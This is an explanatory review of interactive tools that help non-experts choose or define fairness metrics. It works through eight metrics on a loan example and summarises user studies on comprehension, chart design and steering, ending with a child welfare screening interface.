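# Interactive tools that let non-experts choose or define fairness metrics

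## What it takes to choose or define a fairness metric

Banks, employers, courts and welfare agencies use automated systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, bail or a visit from a caseworker. A fairness metric is a formula that measures how equally such a system's decisions treat people, usually by comparing two groups such as men and women. There are many fairness metrics, and the same decisions can be perfectly equal by one and plainly unequal by another. Someone therefore has to choose which metric to use, and that person is usually a data scientist.

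Researchers have built interactive tools that let non-experts, meaning people without training or professional experience in AI, choose or define a fairness metric. Some of the intended users are decision subjects, the people the system makes decisions about, such as loan applicants. Others are domain experts, such as loan officers and recruiters, who know the field of the decision well but usually not the software. Choosing or defining a metric involves several choices, partly mathematical and partly moral, and judging whether a tool serves its users requires knowing what those choices are.

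### Why there is a choice at all

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, report that 109 fairness metrics have been proposed and more than 20 are widely used. They say specialists tend to choose popular metrics that are easy to compute, or whichever ones their organisation used last time. Specialists also often apply the same metric to every protected feature (a personal characteristic, such as age or gender, on which the law forbids discrimination). Nearly half of the studies that try to reduce unfairness rely on a single metric.

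That habit can do harm because fairness metrics can conflict. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of the black and white defendants labelled high-risk did reoffend. Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traced the dispute to a difference in base rates, the share of each group who reoffended, which was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When base rates differ, a label that is equally reliable for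 two groups must produce unequal error rates.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a more general result at about the same time. It considers three conditions on a risk score: a given score should correspond to the same probability of a positive outcome in every group, people who will turn out positive should receive the same average score in every group, and so should people who will turn out negative. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The theorem applies to human judges and loan officers as well as software.

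Mathematical results narrow the choice of metric but don't settle it. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, likewise hold that the right metric depends on ethical standards, legal requirements and how the system is used. The choice also involves trade-offs. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out the best bail policy under several metrics and found that equalising detention rates or error rates generally requires a different risk cut-off for each race. For example, a court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but black defendants only if they score above 6. A single cut-off for everyone protects the public better and is itself one idea of equality, but it leaves the racial disparities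 in place. Data scientists' training doesn't tell them which of these a community should prefer, and this is the main argument for involving other people in the choice.

### Eight metrics and one set of loan decisions

Tools for non-experts mostly offer metrics from a set of eight. Six measure group fairness by comparing rates between groups, and two measure individual fairness by comparing how similar individuals are treated. All eight concern whether the decisions are fair (outcome fairness), not whether the way of reaching them is fair (procedural fairness), which includes, for instance, which features the system uses.

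Take a lender whose system has decided on 200 applications, half from group A and half from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 48 | 32 |
| Would not repay | 40 | 60 |
| Would not repay, and approved | 12 | 18 |
| All approved | 60 | 50 |

In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means that the system approves the applicant, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group. P means probability, and the vertical bar means "among those with". Each group metric is the size of a gap between groups, so zero means perfect equality.

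**Demographic parity**, also called statistical parity, is the gap between the groups' approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Here the difference in approval rates is 60% − 50%, or 10 points. The same two rates can also form a ratio, 50/60 = 0.83, which is the measure American employment regulation uses. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, addressed adverse impact in hiring tools that use AI. Researchers also apply the four-fifths rule outside employment, and this lender passes it because 0.83 is above 0.8. Approval rates of 20% and 10% would fail the rule, with a ratio of 0.5, even though they are also 10 points apart.

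Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified applicants from one group and choosing carelessly from the other, as long as the approval percentages match. Second, it rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups repay at different rates. If 60 applicants in group A and 40 in an equally large group B would repay, a lender who predicted this perfectly would approve exactly those applicants. The ratio of approval rates would then be 0.67, below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires.

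**Equal opportunity**, which Hardt and his co-authors proposed instead, is the gap in approval rates among people who would repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The system approves 48 of 60 such applicants in group A and 32 of 40 in group B. Both rates are 80%, so the gap is zero.

**Predictive equality** is the same gap among people who would not repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

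The difference is again zero, since 12 of 40 and 18 of 60 are both 30%. The moral meaning of this rate depends on the setting, which can easily confuse newcomers. In lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who will default, which at least at first benefits the borrower. In the insurance example that Ruf and Detyniecki use, a positive is a suspicion of fraud, and a false positive is an honest customer under investigation.

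**Equalized odds** requires both equal opportunity and predictive equality. The tools usually report the larger of the two gaps, which is zero here, so the lender treats the groups alike by this standard. The standard depends on an accurate record of who "would repay". *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of arrest records. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, the records reflect the patrols as well as the crimes, and equal error rates measured against those records do not correct the distortion.

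The **outcome test** starts from the other end, with the people the system approved, and compares how many of them repay:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) − P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Of group A's 60 approved applicants, 48 repay (80%), and of group B's 50, 32 repay (64%), a gap of 16 points. This test is usually read to mean that the group with the higher repayment rate had to meet a stricter standard for approval, so the lender may be too strict with group A. For the same decisions, demographic parity raised the opposite suspicion, that group B loses out, and equalized odds raised none.

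The outcome test also has a flaw, which *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates with police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search everyone whose chance is above 10%, they will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. The test suggests bias against black drivers, although the officers apply the same threshold to everyone. The rates differ because of drivers far above the threshold, and only drivers close to it would reveal where it is.

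**Conditional statistical parity** is demographic parity within a slice of applicants who share some "legitimate" feature L, one that may properly influence the decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = B)

To apply conditional statistical parity to the example, suppose that 80 applicants in group A and 60 in group B have been in their job for over a year, and that the system approves 70% of those applicants and 20% of the rest in both groups. It then approves 56 + 4 = 60 applicants in group A and 42 + 8 = 50 in group B, as in the table. This satisfies conditional statistical parity exactly, although the ten-point gap in overall approvals remains. Whether the parity is reassuring depends on why fewer people in group B have steady jobs. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that it is hard to find legitimate features that are not correlated with race or another protected feature.

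#### Why the lender cannot simply fix everything

An equation from Chouldechova, restated for loans, ties the quantities together. Let p be the share of a group who would repay, R the share of approved applicants who repay, T the approval rate among those who would repay and F the approval rate among those who would not. Then

F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − R)/R × T

For group A this gives 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30, as it should. Suppose the lender wants to pass the outcome test by raising R to 80% in group B while keeping T at 80%. Group B's F becomes 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 0.13, so the system may approve only 8 of the 60 applicants who would default, down from 18. The system no longer satisfies predictive equality, because F is 30% in group A and 13% in group B. Approvals in group B also fall from 50 to 40, which lowers the ratio of approval rates to 0.67, below four-fifths.

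Achieving demographic parity while keeping equalized odds is no easier. If T and F are the same in both groups, the approval rates are 0.6T + 0.4F in group A and 0.4T + 0.6F in group B, a difference of 0.2 × (T − F). The gap closes only when T equals F, which means the system approves future defaulters as readily as applicants who will repay.

#### The two individual metrics

**Consistency** measures whether similar people get similar decisions, an aim that Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, pursued alongside group fairness. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, compute it by finding each applicant's five nearest neighbours in the data and comparing decisions:

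1 − average over all applicants of | ŷ − mean ŷ of the five nearest neighbours |

Here ŷ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and the vertical bars mean the size of the difference. If the system approves an applicant and four of the five neighbours, the difference is |1 − 0.8| = 0.2. A score of 100% means that everyone got the same answer as their neighbours. A system that refuses every applicant also scores 100%, so the score doesn't measure whether the shared answer is a good one. To identify the nearest neighbours, somebody has to decide which features count towards similarity and how heavily, and that decision can determine the result in advance.

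**Counterfactual fairness** concerns one person in two worlds: would the decision have been the same had the applicant belonged to another group? In the original definition by Kusner and colleagues, the chance of each decision y must be the same in the actual world and in the altered one, for a person with features x who in fact belongs to group a:

P(Ŷ[G←a] = y | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ[G←b] = y | X = x, G = a)

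The arrow means "had the group been". Evaluating that counterfactual requires a causal model, because belonging to a different group would also have changed other things about the person, such as their neighbourhood, schooling or job.

The tools run a simpler test. They flip only the one feature in each applicant's record, run the system again, and report the share of applicants whose decision stays the same. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a 2025 survey, describes an "Unfairness Score" that instead counts the people whose decision changes.

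The two versions can give opposite results, as an example in the original paper shows. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car colour alone overcharges that race. This is unfair under the causal definition, since the same person might have bought a different car if their race had been different. The pricing still passes the flip test, because race is not an input and flipping it changes no price. If the insurer adds race to a linear model, the model can correct for the preference for red cars that is unrelated to aggressive driving, and its prices become counterfactually fair. The model then fails the flip test, because race now affects the calculation. A user who sees "100% counterfactually fair" may therefore be looking at a system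 that never receives the feature in question.

### What the user has to decide

Before picking a metric from such a list, the user must choose which features to examine. Gender and age are obvious candidates, but an applicant may care just as much about being judged by occupation. The user must then define the groups to compare. Gender is usually recorded in categories, but age needs a cutoff, which is 25 in the credit tools that Luo and colleagues built. Moving the cutoff would change every group metric for age. Some tools also let users combine features to form groups such as young women, but rates for small subgroups are unreliable.

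The fairness threshold is the largest departure from perfect equality that the user accepts as fair. Luo and colleagues report two conventions among specialists, a ratio of at least 80% and a difference of at most 10 percentage points. The lender above meets both for demographic parity, with a difference of exactly 10 points. The direction of the scale can also confuse users. In the tool from the *EARN Fairness* study, 0% means perfect fairness on the group metrics and 100% means perfect fairness on the individual ones, so a strict user has to drag one slider down and the other up. A fairness criterion consists of a metric, the features or groups it applies to, and a threshold, and all three are needed to judge whether a system passes or fails. Finally, a user with several criteria has to rank them, because two will sooner or later conflict.

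Designers put these decisions to people in several ways. The simplest is to have users read definitions and charts and say what they think of them. Some tools also let users pick a metric from a menu. In others, users answer questions about the situation, such as whether the law requires equal selection rates, and the tool derives the metric from their answers. In a fourth approach, users judge outcomes without seeing a metric. They compare two models, divide loan money between applicants or mark decisions as fair or unfair, and the researchers work out which metric best fits their judgements. The most demanding approach is to have users write the formula, as in a metric builder made for loan officers.

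Luo and colleagues describe the trade-off between direct and indirect methods. Indirect methods let people judge outcomes without learning the mathematics, but people can't object to a metric attributed to them if they can't see it. Their choice between two models could also reflect something other than fairness, such as a dislike of one model's overall approval rate. Direct methods show the metric but require more explanation. In the lending example, for instance, the user has to understand that the 80% of equal opportunity and the 80% of the outcome test are shares of different sets of people.

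The best-known fairness tools, IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn, Google's What-If Tool and the audit toolkit Aequitas, were built for data scientists and other specialists and do not try to explain any of this. AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn are code libraries. The What-If Tool has a visual interface and needs little programming, but users must still supply a trained model and know what a false positive rate is. Luo and colleagues observe that such toolkits mostly offer the metrics specialists already favour and leave out people without AI expertise. They are relevant here mainly because tools for non-experts can draw on them; the consistency score above, for instance, follows the version in AI Fairness 360.

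### Liking, ease, understanding and correct use

Claims that non-experts "can use" a fairness tool rest on several kinds of evidence, and one kind cannot replace another. The weakest is that people like the tool. Study participants often praise a prototype, particularly when one of its designers is in the room, and their praise may be about its appearance.

Ease of use is a separate matter, and standard questionnaires measure it. The System Usability Scale has ten statements that users rate from 1 to 5, including that the system was easy to use and that they felt very confident using it. NASA-TLX measures how demanding a task felt. Both record the user's own impression of the session, so neither can detect a confident mistake. A person who mistakes the 64% in the outcome test for group B's approval rate may still find the chart very easy to use.

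Studies need to measure understanding separately. Subjective understanding is how well people think they understand a metric or tool, and objective understanding is how well they answer test questions about it, as in one study of 70 users of a hiring dashboard. Test questions can also miss whether people understand what a metric is for. One participant in the *EARN Fairness* study could follow how the metrics were calculated but did not know "what the point is". That person might pass a test on the calculations and still have no reason to prefer one metric to another.

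A person has used the tool correctly if the criterion they end up with expresses what they wanted. A user might believe that everyone able to repay should have the same chance of a loan, but select demographic parity because "parity" sounds right. This user likes the tool, finds it easy and may even be able to recite the definition, but has still chosen the wrong metric. In the lending example, they would see a ten-point gap and call for changes to a system that already did what they wanted. To catch this error, researchers need a record of the user's aim that is independent of the chosen metric, such as concrete cases the user judged beforehand.

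Help from a researcher complicates all four. In a facilitated session, a researcher explains the tool and answers the participant's questions. This is a sensible way to study how people reason about fairness, but a poor way to learn whether they could manage alone. One statement on the System Usability Scale is about needing a technical person's support to use the system, and a participant who has had that support for two hours would have trouble rating it.

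## Whether lay people understand definitions and charts of fairness

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people understood fairness metrics, whereas much of the early research on these metrics and the public examined which ones people found fair. The study used online surveys, so no researcher was available to explain what a participant had missed.

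### Written definitions

The first survey, in August 2019, had 147 participants from a commercial panel, roughly matched to the American population in ethnicity and education. Each participant read a short scenario about hiring, employee awards or a student art project, and then a plain-language version of demographic parity, presented as the rule the decision-maker had to follow to be fair. In the hiring version, women's share of the job offers had to equal their share of the applicants. Saha and colleagues did not mention algorithms in the text because they did not want opinions about computers to affect the answers.

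Nine questions then tested whether participants could work out what the rule implied. One was whether the rule always allows a manager to make offers only to the best-qualified applicants. It doesn't, because if 40 of 100 applicants are women and there are ten offers, four must go to women, even if the ten strongest applicants are all men. Participants got 6.2 of the nine questions right on average, which is better than guessing. But seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would get three or four of those right.

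Saha and colleagues checked whether their quiz measured understanding, since it might have measured patience instead. Its Cronbach's alpha was 0.71, just above the usual minimum of 0.7. This statistic approaches 1 when people who do well on one question also do well on the others. Participants who correctly explained the rule in their own words averaged 7.7 on the quiz, and those who explained it wrongly averaged 4.2.

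Pilot interviews had also shown that some people ignored the rule and answered from their own idea of fairness. In the survey, 57 of 146 participants admitted doing this at least in part. They averaged under 5 points, against 7.1 for those who said they had applied only the rule, and were less able to explain it. Dislike of the rule doesn't seem to explain their answers, since people who disliked it were more likely to stick to it. Any study that asks lay people to judge a metric runs the same risk of collecting opinions about something else.

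The second survey, in early 2020, had 349 participants and used only the hiring scenario. Saha and colleagues added pictures and randomly assigned each person to one of four rules: demographic parity, equalized odds, or one of two versions of equal opportunity. The first version compared the shares of qualified men and women the manager rejected (the false negative rate), and the second compared the shares of unqualified men and women who received offers (the false positive rate). The second version is also called predictive equality.

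The quiz was much less reliable this time, with an alpha of only 0.38 over all participants. Saha and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that fitted badly, separately for each rule, and scored people on the share of the remaining questions they got right.

| Rule | Alpha before dropping questions | Questions kept | Score compared with demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | – |
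| Equalized odds | 0.62 | 8 of 9 | 8 points lower |
| Equal opportunity, false positives | 0.49 | 7 of 9 | 5 points lower |
| Equal opportunity, false negatives | 0.39 | 4 of 9 | 11 points lower |

The average score was 53%, which is poor for a quiz of mostly yes-or-no questions. Only the false-negative version was clearly harder than demographic parity, since the other two differences were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Several participants wrote that they could not see why a manager would turn down qualified people, and Saha and colleagues think many got stuck on this.

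The false-negative rule is the same metric as equal opportunity in the loan example. A system that approves 80% of the applicants who would repay refuses 20% of them, so equalising one rate equalises the other. Saha and colleagues did not test a version worded in terms of qualified people who are hired, so the wording rather than the metric may have caused the difficulty. The ranking of the rules is also uncertain because each rule ended up with its own quiz, and the hardest one had only four questions.

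Education predicted understanding better than age, gender or ethnicity did. Participants with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school. Saha and colleagues find this troubling because they expect biased systems to do the most harm to people with less education, who may then find it harder to argue their own case.

Participants' confidence was an unreliable guide to how well they understood the rules. In the first survey, people who felt sure they could apply the rule tended to score higher. In the second, which used harder rules, confidence was no longer related to scores, although the typical participant still agreed with the statement "I am confident I know how to apply" the rule.

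Approval of a rule was no better a sign that people understood it. In the first survey, people who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 points and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule also see its drawbacks or, more worryingly, that people who don't understand it won't object to it. In the second survey, the correlation between liking the rule and understanding it was only −0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores. That is too weak to support either explanation, but it does show that a participant who approves of a metric has not necessarily understood it.

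These surveys tested whether people understood a paragraph and a picture, not a tool. Later studies tested understanding of software. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), for example, tested 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers on a fairness dashboard. Others found stronger evidence that understanding lowers approval. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 non-experts charts that explain individual loan decisions by how much each feature, such as age or income, counted for or against the applicant, and asked questions such as which feature had mattered most. The charts that people understood better also led them to see more bias and trust the model less. Kaufman and colleagues then altered the charts and got the same result, so the link is causal. Lower trust was the right response because the models were biased.

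### Charts as teaching aids

People who don't understand a written fairness rule might understand a chart. Yan, Zhou and colleagues tested this at the University of Utah in *Exploring Visualization for Fairness in AI Education*. They built a teaching module for business students with six interactive parts that let students train a small loan model, compare four fairness metrics and try out methods of reducing bias. A six-week course used the module in 2022. The course's two instructors praised the module, but they had also co-written the study. Only six students took the course, and three of them answered the survey.

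The experiment that followed is much better evidence. It had 413 participants, all from the business school, and the analysis covers the 382 who were not studying computer science. Everyone learned one metric, disparate impact, the ratio of two groups' approval rates used in the four-fifths rule. One group of participants read text with pictures of confusion matrices, tables that count a model's right and wrong decisions. Another group saw those tables next to a chart of the metric. A third had the same tables and chart, and could change the numbers in the tables to see how the metric changed.

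Participants answered the same questions before and after reading, and got 17% right the first time. Their scores rose about 13 percentage points more with either kind of chart than with text and pictures, though the true advantage could be anywhere from under 1 point to about 25. Yan and colleagues also asked harder questions that required participants to reason with the metric. The three groups did not differ on these, and all did badly. The charts helped people recall what they had read but not reason with it, and choosing a metric requires reasoning.

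Only 16 of the 122 people who could change the numbers did so, although designers of fairness tools tend to assume that users will explore. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about interaction, because the interactive group was in effect a second group with a static chart. Seven of the 16 praised the feature and said that it helped them see how the metric works, but they had chosen to try it and may have been the more interested students. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether the others overlooked the feature, had no interest in it or found it hard to use. They suspect that the long explanatory text put people off.

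Participants who saw the static chart learned as much as any other group, but only 23% of their comments were positive, compared with 33% in each of the other groups. Preferences also differed among users of *FairVizARD* (2025), a visual tool for checking fairness in ride-sharing. When they compared it with a plain dashboard of numbers, many found the numbers quicker to take in, while others valued the detail of the visual display.

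### The same data, a different judgement

A display can also affect what people consider fair. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) recruited 80 Americans online and analysed the answers of 75. Participants judged whether a system should use particular features, which is a question of procedural fairness, and were not asked to judge fairness metrics. One scenario was predicting reoffending, with the COMPAS data from Broward County, and the other was predicting whether borrowers would repay.

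Each participant considered ten combinations of a feature and a grouping, such as age by sex, prior convictions by seriousness of the charge, or loan amount by loan length. For each, they decided whether the system should include the feature and rated its fairness from 0 to 100%. Half saw the data as a scatterplot and half as a short written summary that sorted people into three bands. Within each half, some saw separate displays for people who did and did not reoffend or repay, while the others saw everyone together.

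Overall, participants were more likely to include a feature when they read about it in text, but the direction of the effect depended on the kind of feature. In the lending scenario, van Berkel and colleagues' statistical model implies that text roughly doubled the odds of including the loan amount but more than halved the odds of including age. Showing the true outcomes had no overall effect, though it made people less willing to include features in the reoffending scenario and made no difference in the lending one.

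Van Berkel and colleagues suggest that the scatterplots made differences between groups easier to see, but the plots may instead have confused people. Participants who saw scatterplots split by outcome were the least confident, and one called the graphs "incredibly difficult for me to decipher". We can't tell which explanation is right, because the experiment tested general skill at reading graphs but not whether people had read these particular graphs correctly. Most participants did understand the task, since they rejected decoy features such as using a borrower's weight to predict repayment. However, 17 of the 75 had got one of two simple questions about the background wrong.

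Women also gave the features a lower average fairness rating than men (53% against 65%). People with more education gave lower ratings, felt less confident and more often wanted further information. This fits Saha and colleagues' finding that people's confidence does not always match their understanding. A tool that collects lay judgements will therefore get different answers depending on who uses it, as well as on how it draws its charts.

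*My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) found that people chose a fair model more often when they read the models' results as text than when they saw them as bars. The 1,326 participants repeatedly chose which of two models should invest their money, or a client's, knowing only what each had earned for men and for women. One model earned the same for both sexes, and the other earned more on average. For example, one returned 50% to everybody, and the other returned 40% to men and 80% to women. Gaba and colleagues had predicted the effect of format because they expected printed numbers to make differences easy to work out and bars to draw attention to the largest value.

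Presenting fairness information as text or as a chart affects how people judge it, and neither format is clearly better. Text made people more sensitive to inequality in the investment game, but more willing to accept most features in van Berkel and colleagues' experiment.

### Displays that change what people do

Two other experiments measured what people produced when shown a fairness display. In *Help or Hinder?*, a master's thesis at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, Shrestha (2023) asked 200 people to play a scholarship administrator. Three teachers had each ranked 30 students, by maths, reading and writing, and the administrator had to merge the rankings into one that represented all three and was fair to five racial groups.

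Half the participants used FairFuse, a tool that scores how each group fares in a ranking. The score is roughly how often a member of the group ranks above a member of another group. A score of 0.5 means even treatment, and a higher score means the group has more than its share of high positions. A shaded band shows the gap between the scores of the best- and worst-treated groups. This gap is the overall disparity score, and 0 means perfect parity. FairFuse also has a chart of how closely the rankings agree and a slider for generating a fairer merged ranking with an algorithm. The other half used ConsensusFuse, the same tool without these features.

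| Task | FairFuse | ConsensusFuse |
|---|---|---|
| Name the racial groups with an undue advantage in the maths ranking | 84% | 23% |
| Name the most unfair of the three rankings | 83% | 40% |
| Name the ranking that favours white students most | 97% | 81% |
| Name the teacher's ranking least like the merged one | 65% | 45% |

Averaged over these four tasks, 82% of answers were right with FairFuse and 47% with ConsensusFuse. These figures show that lay people can read an unfamiliar fairness score off a chart after a short tutorial, which is useful to know because Saha and colleagues' participants did so badly with written rules. They do not show that the display nearly doubled people's broader ability to recognise unfairness, because the correct answers to the fairness questions came from scores that only FairFuse users could see.

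Some ConsensusFuse users reasoned sensibly, but by a different standard from the disparity score. One worked out that all the white students but only 28.5% of the black students were in the top half of a ranking. Another called a ranking the most unfair because it put black students so low. Shrestha counts such reasoning about a single group as a source of wrong answers, because the disparity score depends on the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups. But many people would judge fairness by how the worst-treated group fares.

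In the last task, participants built a merged ranking. FairFuse users' rankings had an average disparity score of 0.15, compared with 0.31 for ConsensusFuse users, and both groups stayed about equally close to the teachers' rankings. It is unclear how much of this large difference came from the display, because FairFuse users could move the slider and have the algorithm reorder the students, while ConsensusFuse users had to drag students up and down by hand.

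In *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026) studied people who build models themselves with no-code tools, which let users choose from menus. The researchers made a simple tool of this kind at Clemson University and gave participants ten minutes to build the most accurate predictor of mortgage approval they could. Participants ticked the features the model should use, picked one of three algorithms and pressed a button to train it. They could then look at the results and try again.

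Li and Toxtli-Hernández recruited 48 people with at least some college education and excluded 14 for failing attention checks or ignoring instructions, which left 17 in each of two conditions. Participants in both conditions saw how accurate their model was, and those in one condition also received two kinds of fairness feedback. If they ticked race, gender or ethnicity, a notice warned them that the choice might introduce bias, though they could ignore it. After training, a chart showed each demographic group's true positive rate, the rate that equal opportunity compares.

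People who received the feedback used an average of 1.12 of the three sensitive features in their final models, compared with 2.35 in the other group. The largest equal opportunity gap in each model averaged 4.7 percentage points with the feedback and 14.2 without it. Both differences are too large to attribute to chance, even in such a small sample. But everyone who saw the notice also saw the chart, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also did not test participants' understanding, and someone could have unticked "race" after seeing the notice without ever looking at the chart.

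The results on people's opinions are weaker. Usability ratings averaged 68 out of 100 with the feedback and 72 without. Li and Toxtli-Hernández take the lack of a significant difference as a sign that the feedback does not harm usability, but with 34 people the data are also compatible with a drop of about eleven points. They had expected people who received the feedback to rate their own models as more morally acceptable, but the ratings were slightly lower (3.05 against 3.60 on a seven-point scale), which may be due to chance. They attribute this to growing moral awareness, but it could as easily reflect the discomfort of people who had seen a chart of disparities and did not know how to interpret it.

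Commercial products offer little help of this sort. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) reviewed eight tools that automate model building, four with a graphical interface and four code libraries, to see how they would serve human resources departments. Few warned users about bias or showed fairness metrics by group, and most gave users no meaningful way to adjust fairness settings. Narayanan worked through the tools step by step as a non-expert might, but did not test them with human resources staff. The review can therefore show which features are missing, but not how real users would use them.

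### Informing users or steering them

A fairness display can change a decision by informing users, who then act on something they care about, or by steering them towards whatever the designer has marked as good. Both produce smaller gaps between groups, so researchers cannot tell from the gaps alone which one happened.

The fairness metric seemed to steer some participants in the FairFuse study. Some pushed the fairness slider to its maximum and left it there, and one wrote that a threshold of 1 "seems to do the job?" When asked which teacher's ranking differed most from the merged one, many justified their answer by comparing disparity scores. The score did not apply here, because two rankings can have the same score and still order the students quite differently. FairFuse had a separate chart for this question, but many overlooked it. Shrestha concludes that showing a fairness metric can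 lead people to trust it too much.

The notice in the Clemson experiment carries a similar risk because it suggests that leaving out race or gender makes a model fairer. The gaps did shrink in that experiment, but the example of the insurer and the red cars shows that leaving them out doesn't always help. The chart also measured models against lenders' past decisions, so it could not reveal discrimination by the lenders themselves. Error rates measured against arrest records have the same weakness.

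The clearest way to separate the two effects is to give people a wrong signal and see whether they follow it. In a further experiment, Gaba and colleagues labelled one of the two investment models as biased, sometimes falsely. Participants could compare the returns for men and women, but they avoided the labelled model even when it was the fairer one. Kaufman and colleagues found a related effect with explanation charts. They made a model look less biased by changing only the design of a chart, and people trusted the model more although it was as biased as before.

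A tool that steers its users can still do good. A mortgage applicant gains from a smaller gap whether or not the person who built the model understood the gap, and a warning that works in ten minutes may do more good than a course that few people finish. But steering is a serious problem when a tool is meant to find out what its users think is fair, because users who simply follow the display repeat the designer's opinion.

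In all these experiments, the researchers chose the fairness measure beforehand, and participants could not replace it. Saha and colleagues assigned people a rule, the Utah students learned only disparate impact, and the users of FairFuse and of the Clemson tool each worked with one idea of equality. Van Berkel and colleagues let people choose features but not metrics. Some participants would probably have wanted a different measure. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), a study of 85 people, participants often judged equal rates to be unfair when they thought the groups differed for legitimate reasons. FairFuse would have shown such a person a gap to close and given them no way to object that it was the wrong one.

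## Choosing among three metrics in child welfare screening

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 parents and social workers about a system that predicts child maltreatment and asked whether it should follow each of three fairness rules. During the interviews, participants explored the system's predictions in a tool that Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, call the Fairness Elicitation Interface.

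### Deciding which reports to investigate

The study was based on child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When a teacher or relative reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, the county's call screeners gather information from the caller and official records, then decide whether to open an investigation. Since August 2016 they have also seen a risk score, which draws on the family's history with child welfare, the courts and public assistance. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) stresses that staff make the decision. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a page for the public, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Allegheny County DHS (2024) defines it more exactly as the estimated chance of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within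 two years.

The difference between harm and removal affects any metric based on error rates. If judges remove children from some families more readily than from others, a prediction can count as correct because it reflects that harshness.

In child welfare screening, a false positive can send an investigator to a family that has done nothing wrong, and a false negative can leave a child in danger. Critics such as Virginia Eubanks, who wrote *Automating Inequality*, object that screening tools single out poor families, because the government holds more data on people who use its services. Black children are over-represented among those whom agencies investigate and place in foster care.

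Cheng and colleagues wanted to hear from parents, who could realistically be subject to screening decisions, and from social workers, who are domain experts and may have to act on screening scores. Chouldechova (2020), in *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, cites an estimate that 37.4% of American children experience an investigation by the age of 18. Cheng and colleagues cite a system for rescheduling Boston's schools as a warning of what happens when designers don't consult the people affected. The system was supposed to cut bus costs and improve racial equity, but it overlooked the burden on families with children at several schools and failed for lack of public support.

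### The screen and the interviewer

The Fairness Elicitation Interface has three views. In the group view, the user picks a performance measure from a menu and a feature to group the children by, such as age. A bar chart then shows the measure for each group, with a written description underneath.

The case-by-case view shows two children's cases side by side on cards. Each card lists the features the algorithm used, with its prediction at the top, and users can bring up other cases at random. The view helps users judge whether the two children should receive the same prediction, which is a question of individual fairness.

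The third view is a scatterplot of all the cases, coloured by prediction. One reference case sits at the far left, and the others lie further to the right the less they resemble it. The software computes the distance between cases p and q as

d(p, q) = √( Σ wᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² )

where i runs over the features and wᵢ is the weight that the user gives to each. If two cases differ by 1 on prior referrals and by 2 on age, and both weights are 1, the distance is √5, or about 2.2. A user who thinks age irrelevant can set its weight to zero, and the distance falls to 1. The user thus decides what counts as similar, a decision that the consistency metric leaves to whoever computes it.

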